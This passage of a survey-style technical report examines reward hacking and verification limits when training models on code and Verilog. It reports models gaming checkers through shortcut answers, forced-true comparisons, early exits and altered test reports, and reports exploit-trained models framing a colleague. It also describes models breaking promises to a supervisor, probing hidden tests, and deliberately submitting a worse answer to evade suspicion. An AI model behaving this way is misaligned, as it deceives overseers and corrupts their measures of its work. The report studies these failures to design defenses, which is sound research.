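Helff and colleagues tested models on 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the 250 hardest, GPT-5 nano, the smallest and weakest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, used a shortcut on 184 and found a real rule for only 3%. The usual checker accepts both, so it would have given GPT-5 nano about 77% on that level, compared with about 50% for the full GPT-5, the strongest. When GPT-5 mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its shortcuts rose from 0 to more than 80, and its real solutions rose from 8% to 44% of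 the hardest tasks.

Some of the shortcuts were disguised. GPT-5 wrote one answer in the form of a general rule whose conditions just named particular cars.

None of the models without this kind of reinforcement learning used a shortcut. Helff and colleagues conclude that the training causes the behavior, but the comparison between models is weak evidence for that. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models used no shortcuts even though they had this training. The third, which had a longer run of reinforcement learning, used 13.

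Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model twice for about 500 steps, once with the usual checker as the reward and once with the renamed tasks. In the first run, the two rewards were about the same until about step 250. Then the usual checker's reward kept rising while the reward on renamed tasks stalled, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. They did one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle.

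Renaming should also work for code. One of the patches in Rajan's audit changed its behavior when it found the names of two test functions, so renaming those functions would have exposed it. But renaming doesn't catch an answer that only lists the trains if it identifies each one by its particular mix of colors and lengths.

### What the training can teach beyond the task

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also start to misbehave on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model knowledge of some exploits, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents, and then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. Models that learned to use the exploits went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, but training on the documents alone did not have this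 effect.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's models and training tasks aren't public. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their programming tasks could be exploited in three ways: making every comparison return true, ending the program before the tests ran, and altering the test report. In one version, the prompt included a description of these exploits and an instruction not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most training settings.

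The wider misconduct was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the misconduct rate over six tests. Among models that knew the exploits only from documents, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had the highest average, 12.8%. Most of that came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. The other five tests averaged 2.4%. A copy trained with the exploits disabled also drifted toward misconduct, so it isn't clear how much of this model's behavior came from hacking. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a clearer increase over its own control.

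In the rebuilt experiment, the documents alone also raised the misconduct score of two models before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. The results support the claim that reward hacking can spread to other misconduct, but not that it usually does.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a less dramatic change: whether a model comes to favor its grader's preferences over those of the people it works for. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped.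 The documents describe opposing preferences because a model that reads only about the grader's may assume that everyone else shares them.

Each version then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
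|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second test, on falsifying reports, and in a much larger set of fine-tuned models that had to choose between harmless coding styles, such as single or double quotes. Over the training run, these models increasingly chose the style the grader favored, while their choices in conflicts between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. However, the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests.

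Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, but the method may also overstate how much any model favors the grader. Such a bias would affect the early and late copies alike, so it can't easily explain the growing gap.

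They also tested two models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. In a choice between two ways of writing a loop, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other, so the size of the increase depended heavily on the model.

### Defenses and how they fail

**Hidden tests.** A model can't store the expected answers for test inputs it can't see, and it can't learn them over time if the inputs change between rollouts. The renamed trains are a test of this kind, and training on them removed the shortcut. But models sometimes look for the tests. Højmark and colleagues report that the o3 copies searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of samples on some tasks. They also cite an evaluation by the research organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden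 test suite.

**Isolated execution.** Hidden tests need a barrier between the program and its checker. In iCoder, Yang and colleagues run each Verilog design in a temporary directory with limits on time, memory, files and processes. The system rejects designs that reuse the name of a protected module, and fingerprints the checker's files at startup to detect later changes. Yang and colleagues didn't test training without these measures, but Gupta and Joshi list two studies in which the model could overwrite its evaluator. In one, the model ended up hacking in 99.9% of rollouts, and only 1.2% of its first attempts were correct. In the other, the model learned to hack in two of eight runs that used only reinforcement learning.

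Isolating the checker from the program doesn't prevent exploits that stay within the program's own code. A kernel that copies its input or a Dafny method that returns 0 can earn the reward without access to the checker.

**Unchanged specifications.** Tan's training script ran much the same checks as Ma and colleagues' audit, which stops a model from rewriting the task. The script couldn't catch the cowbell answer because the specification was already too weak when the model received it. Finding weak specifications requires checking the tasks before training, such as by trying wrong outputs against each specification. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing checkers in the same way, by giving them many faulty answers before training begins to see which ones they accept.

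**A second checker.** Running a different check on a sample of rewarded programs can show when the reward and the real goal diverge, as the renamed tasks did at step 250. Once the second checker becomes part of the reward, the model trains against it too, so measuring the divergence requires a third. The checkers also have to make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models used as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes, because they tended to misjudge the same answers.

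**Reading samples.** Tan found the loose contracts after checking only five problems, because by then the model was exploiting them routinely. Rare exploits take more reading. If 1% of rollouts use an exploit, reading 100 random programs gives a 63% chance of seeing it, and reading about 300 gives a 95% chance. It makes sense to read more of the high-reward programs, especially unusually short ones and those that resemble answers to other tasks.

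A model's written reasoning is a less reliable sign of an exploit than the program it submits. Golechha and colleagues found that with a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model, some models reasoned honestly through the problem and then submitted an exploit. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one.

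A check that flags suspiciously good results can miss cheating. In a case Anthropic documented, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

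## What a passing program has been shown to do

A program that passes can be wrong even when the model doesn't cheat and every tool works as intended. Each check establishes something different and relies on assumptions that someone has to confirm separately.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it assumes | A fault that still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The text is valid and every module it uses exists | The compiler's settings match those of the final tools | A counter that raises `full` at 14 instead of 15 |
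| Interface check | The ports have the required names, directions and widths | The task states the right interface | A counter that never leaves 0 |
| Test bench | The outputs were correct for the inputs it tried | The expected outputs are right, and the simulation finished its checks | A 32-bit comparator that always outputs 0 |
| Equivalence check | The outputs match the reference for every allowed input, either for a set number of cycles or for all time | The reference is right, and both designs start in the assumed state | Any mistake that the reference also contains |
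| Proof | The program meets its written specification for every allowed input | The specification is complete, and the verifier and compiler have no relevant bugs | A method that returns 0 when the specification only rules out negative results |

The checks near the bottom establish more about a program but work on fewer programs. Ghorab and colleagues tested their equivalence script on 3,062 circuit tasks by comparing each reference design with itself, and kept only the 1,114 tasks on which this worked without manual adjustment. Without that adjustment, the script could not have confirmed even an answer identical to the reference on the other 64%.

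### How far to trust a pass

A pass from a test bench is weaker evidence on tasks that the model rarely solves. CodeV-R1's automatic test bench accepted 99.7% of correct designs and 35% of wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 200 of them are correct. About 199 correct designs pass, but so do 280 of the 800 wrong ones, so only 42% of the passing designs are correct. If c is the share of attempts that are correct, the general formula is

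P(correct | pass) = TPR × c / (TPR × c + FPR × (1 − c))

| Share of attempts that are correct | Chance that a passing design is correct |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.92 |

To raise the 0.42 to 0.95, the test bench would have to reject 98.7% of wrong designs instead of 65%.

The last row is probably too optimistic for a model trained on the same test bench. Training discourages the mistakes the test bench catches, so those that remain are more likely to be ones it misses. If the test bench accepted 80% of the remaining wrong designs, the chance that a passing design is correct would be 0.83.

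*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* cites a finding that 44.2% of model-written designs that passed RTLLM's test benches failed formal verification. Some of these designs may have been correct, since an expert who examined failing designs from VeriThoughts found that about two-thirds of them followed their descriptions.

Test benches written by models also accept a correct design far more often than they meet the full requirements. *DVBench* (2026) asks AI agents to write complete verification environments, which generate inputs, predict the correct outputs and measure coverage. The Codex agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote environments that compiled on all 95 tasks and accepted the correct circuit on 90, but met the full requirements on only 20.

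### Whether the skill carries over

A pass is evidence about one program. Even a flawless proof of that program doesn't directly support the claim that a model trained on such passes will write correct programs elsewhere. Evidence for that claim has to come from tasks outside the training set, preferably ones that differ from the training tasks in more than their details.

After training on SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues' model produced a verified program for every held-out code generation task. On HumanEval-Nagini, a set of single-function tasks that uses the same verifier, the same model solved 54.4%, up from 40.7% before training. The SWE-Proof proofs were still valid, but the model's success on those tasks was a poor predictor of its performance on a different kind of task.

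The kind of check used in training may matter too. Collini and colleagues tested 18 models on VerilogEval, which uses simulation, and on VeriThoughts, which uses equivalence checks. VeriReason, trained with test-bench rewards, matched or beat general models of similar size on VerilogEval but was only slightly better than general code models of its size on VeriThoughts. The two benchmarks also contain different circuits, so the type of check may not explain the difference.

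Some models' scores depend on how a benchmark words its problems. *RTL-BenchMT* rewrote each problem description in four ways without changing its meaning. CodeV, an earlier model fine-tuned for Verilog, had the largest drop in score, 9.6%, while one of Meta's general Llama models improved by up to 6.1%. Part of CodeV's original score therefore seems to have come from familiarity with the usual wording.

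### Scores on harder circuits

The results for iCoder-27B (September 2026) show how quickly success falls as circuits become more realistic. Yang and colleagues report these scores:

| Benchmark | Measure | Base model | iCoder | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval, from a specification | Average of four attempts | 70.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| RTLLM | Average of four attempts | 49.6% | 68.0% | 64.7% |
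| CVDP | Average of five attempts | 33.9% | 44.1% | 47.7% |
| RealBench, module function | Any of five attempts | 16.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |

VerilogEval's designs average about 17 lines. RealBench has 60 modules from an encryption core, an SD card controller and a processor. *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (2026) reports that they average 320 lines, with specifications of about 10,000 tokens. The drop in scores is larger than the table shows, because RealBench counts a task as solved if any of five attempts works, while the other scores estimate the chance that a single attempt works.

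Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have helped iCoder on RealBench. The model scored 26.7% with one attempt per task before that stage, and 26.7% with five attempts per task afterwards. On RTLLM, reinforcement learning raised the score from 61.2% to 68.0%. The RealBench comparison is only approximate, because the evaluation settings may have changed between the two measurements. At one point, a limit on prompt length silently removed more than two-thirds of the RealBench validation tasks.

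Newer models have nearly solved the short problems. In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote each design in a single call and passed 147 of 152 VerilogEval problems and 39 of 42 RTLLM problems, after faulty problems were removed. The paper attributes part of this success to the model having seen the benchmarks in training.

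Larger circuits remain difficult. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) tested five models on CVDP, on parts of a processor called OR1200, and on parts of a floating-point unit:

| Tasks | Average pass@1 | With assertions and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| CVDP (76) | 39.3% | 50.1% |
| OR1200 (38) | 17.0% | 38.0% |
| Floating-point unit (9) | 4.9% | 19.8% |

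For the last column, the system added formal assertions to each description before the model wrote the design, then used counterexamples to guide repairs. The assertions alone added 6.7 to 11.5 percentage points, so some of the failures probably came from unclear descriptions.

Scores on the same problems can differ widely when the testing rules differ. *CHIPCRAFTBRAIN* (Eryilmaz, 2026) reports 94.7% on 302 CVDP problems for a commercial system that could revise each design up to five times using error messages. The best published result for a single attempt on those problems was 33.6%, from the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference combines the effects of newer models, extra guidance and repeated attempts, so it doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

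A limit on output length can change a ranking. Bhadra first tested seven models with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and three ran out of space and returned no usable code on up to 22 of 60 tasks. With a limit of 16,384, one model moved from fifth place to first. Some other conditions also changed between the runs, but running out of space before writing an answer isn't evidence that a model can't design the circuit.

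### Faults in the benchmarks

The benchmarks contain wrong references and faulty test benches of their own. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* lists 26 problems whose defects affect the verdict:

| Benchmark | Defective problems | Total |
|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | 4 | 156 |
| RTLLM | 8 | 50 |
| ChipBench, self-contained designs | 14 | 30 |

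In nine of these problems, the description specifies one behavior and the test bench checks for another, so any design that passes does not do what the description says. MAGE, a system of cooperating AI agents, passed one of the nine when it used Gemini 4 Argon and couldn't see the official test bench's results. When it could use those results to revise its designs, it passed eight.

Defects in benchmark problems can also make circuits look harder than they are. Eryilmaz's system solved 11 of ChipBench's 30 self-contained problems and 15 of 45 overall, which Eryilmaz took as a sign of a "complexity ceiling". But almost half of the self-contained problems are listed as defective. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, solved 14 of the 16 sound ones in a single call.

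On other benchmarks, the effect is smaller. *RTL-BenchMT* reports that engineers confirmed flaws in 4% to 10% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. Correcting them changed GPT-4o's scores by between −1.3 and +3.8 points. Flaws on that scale can't explain why iCoder scores 86.3% on VerilogEval but 26.7% on RealBench.

The cause of a failure can be hard to find, as with `radix2_div`, a divider problem in RTLLM. Bhadra found that the reference design fails its own test bench because it gives a wrong answer for 123 divided by 123. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* instead attributes the failure to the test bench, which requires a handshake signal that the description never mentions. Under either explanation, failing this problem is poor evidence against a model.

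A pass also means less on RTLLM's larger designs, which generally had more mutants in Bhadra's mutation tests. The median test bench caught all the mutants in the one-third of designs with the fewest, compared with 61.4% in the one-third with the most.

### From a proved model to a working patch

SWE-Proof shows that a proof can be far from the result a user wants. Its 100% verification rate applies only to Nagini models of bug fixes, so Ma and colleagues ran another experiment that required the language model to submit both a proved Nagini program and a patch for the repository.

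| Held-out issues, with the proof specialist | Before this training | Best result during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nagini program verified | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| Patch passed the project's withheld tests | 59.6% | 72.5% |

The percentages match a total of 109 issues, so the number of successful patches rose from 65 to 79. Before this training, 83 issues had a verified Nagini program, so at least 18 of them had a valid proof but a patch that failed.

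A proof of the Nagini program can accompany a bad patch for several reasons:

- The Nagini specification may leave out something that the issue requires.
- The patch may behave differently from the Nagini program. They are separate pieces of code, and the verifier checks only the Nagini program.
- The patch may contain the right logic in the wrong place, such as a function that the failing code never calls.
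- The change may break other code in the project that relied on the old behavior.

The withheld tests check the patch itself, but they are incomplete too. SWE-Proof takes its issues from SWE-bench Verified, where Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed. The share of patches that fix the issue may therefore be lower than the 72.5% pass rate.

The experiment also doesn't show that learning to prove the Nagini programs improved the patches. The reward also rose for each failing project test that the patch fixed and fell for each passing test that it broke, and the model could have improved from this part of the reward alone. In a run without the proof specialist, verification rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the share of successful patches showed no clear upward trend, starting at 62.4% and peaking at 68.8%, four issues behind the run with the specialist.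 A run trained only on the patch tests would help separate the two effects.

With the specialist, the share of successful patches on the training issues rose from 52.7% to 82.4%, more than twice the gain on held-out issues. Much of what the model learned apparently applied only to the issues or projects it had trained on.

### What functional checks leave out

Functional checks test whether a program gives the right outputs, but a circuit can pass them in simulation and still be too slow to use, because its signals must travel through the gates and settle before the next clock edge. In his benchmark, Bhadra therefore synthesizes each design that passes the functional tests and uses a timing tool to add up the delays along its paths. A design that misses its clock target scores 0. The target is 10 nanoseconds for 56 of the 60 tasks and longer for the other four, which involve heavier arithmetic.

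Functionally equivalent designs can also differ greatly in area and power, as Eryilmaz points out. The formally verified circuits in *FormalRTL* were typically larger and slower than engineers' versions. Power is harder to judge automatically because it depends on how often signals switch in actual use. Bhadra's estimate leaves out this switching activity and correlates strongly with area (0.90), so it adds little information about power.

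Circuits with several clocks can fail in ways that ordinary simulation doesn't show. When a signal passes from one clock to another, it may change just as the receiving flip-flop reads it, which can leave the flip-flop between 0 and 1 until it settles. Simulators and equivalence checkers normally treat every reading as a clean 0 or 1, so an unprotected design can pass both. Sending a number across is riskier because several bits can change at once. When the four-bit counter goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000), all its bits change, and a circuit on another clock may read a mixture of old and new bits, such as 0 or 15. Engineers often use a code in which only one bit changes at a time, and they run separate tools to find unsafe crossings.

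Simulation can also differ from the finished hardware. Suppose a model writes the counter like this:

```
initial count = 4'd0;

always @(posedge clk)
  if (!reset) count <= count + 4'd1;
```

This counter pauses during a reset but doesn't return to 0. In simulation it starts at 0, so it passes a test bench that resets it only once, at the beginning. In a manufactured chip, the counter can start at any value, and the reset won't clear it. A test bench that also resets the counter partway through would catch the mistake.

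A correct design can also fail in simulation. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of hardware code, found six supposedly faulty designs that were equivalent to their references. They had failed only because of simulation details, such as an explicit delay or a reference that relied on an `initial` block with no hardware counterpart.

Security must be checked separately. An encryption circuit can produce every output correctly while its power consumption reveals the secret key to someone who measures it. Almost any random test would also miss a back door that opens for a single 32-bit value. An equivalence check would find the back door if it changed an output, unless the reference contained the same back door.

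Functional checks also don't show whether people can maintain the code. A model could write the counter as a table of 16 cases with meaningless signal names, and it would pass an equivalence check just as the one-line version would. For software, the coding company Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark (October 2026) tests whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change. A maintainer might reject a patch that passes every test because it duplicates existing code or makes the next change harder. This judgment is difficult to use as a training reward because maintainers can't review millions of rollouts, and a model trained to imitate their decisions would be another judge for the code model to exploit.
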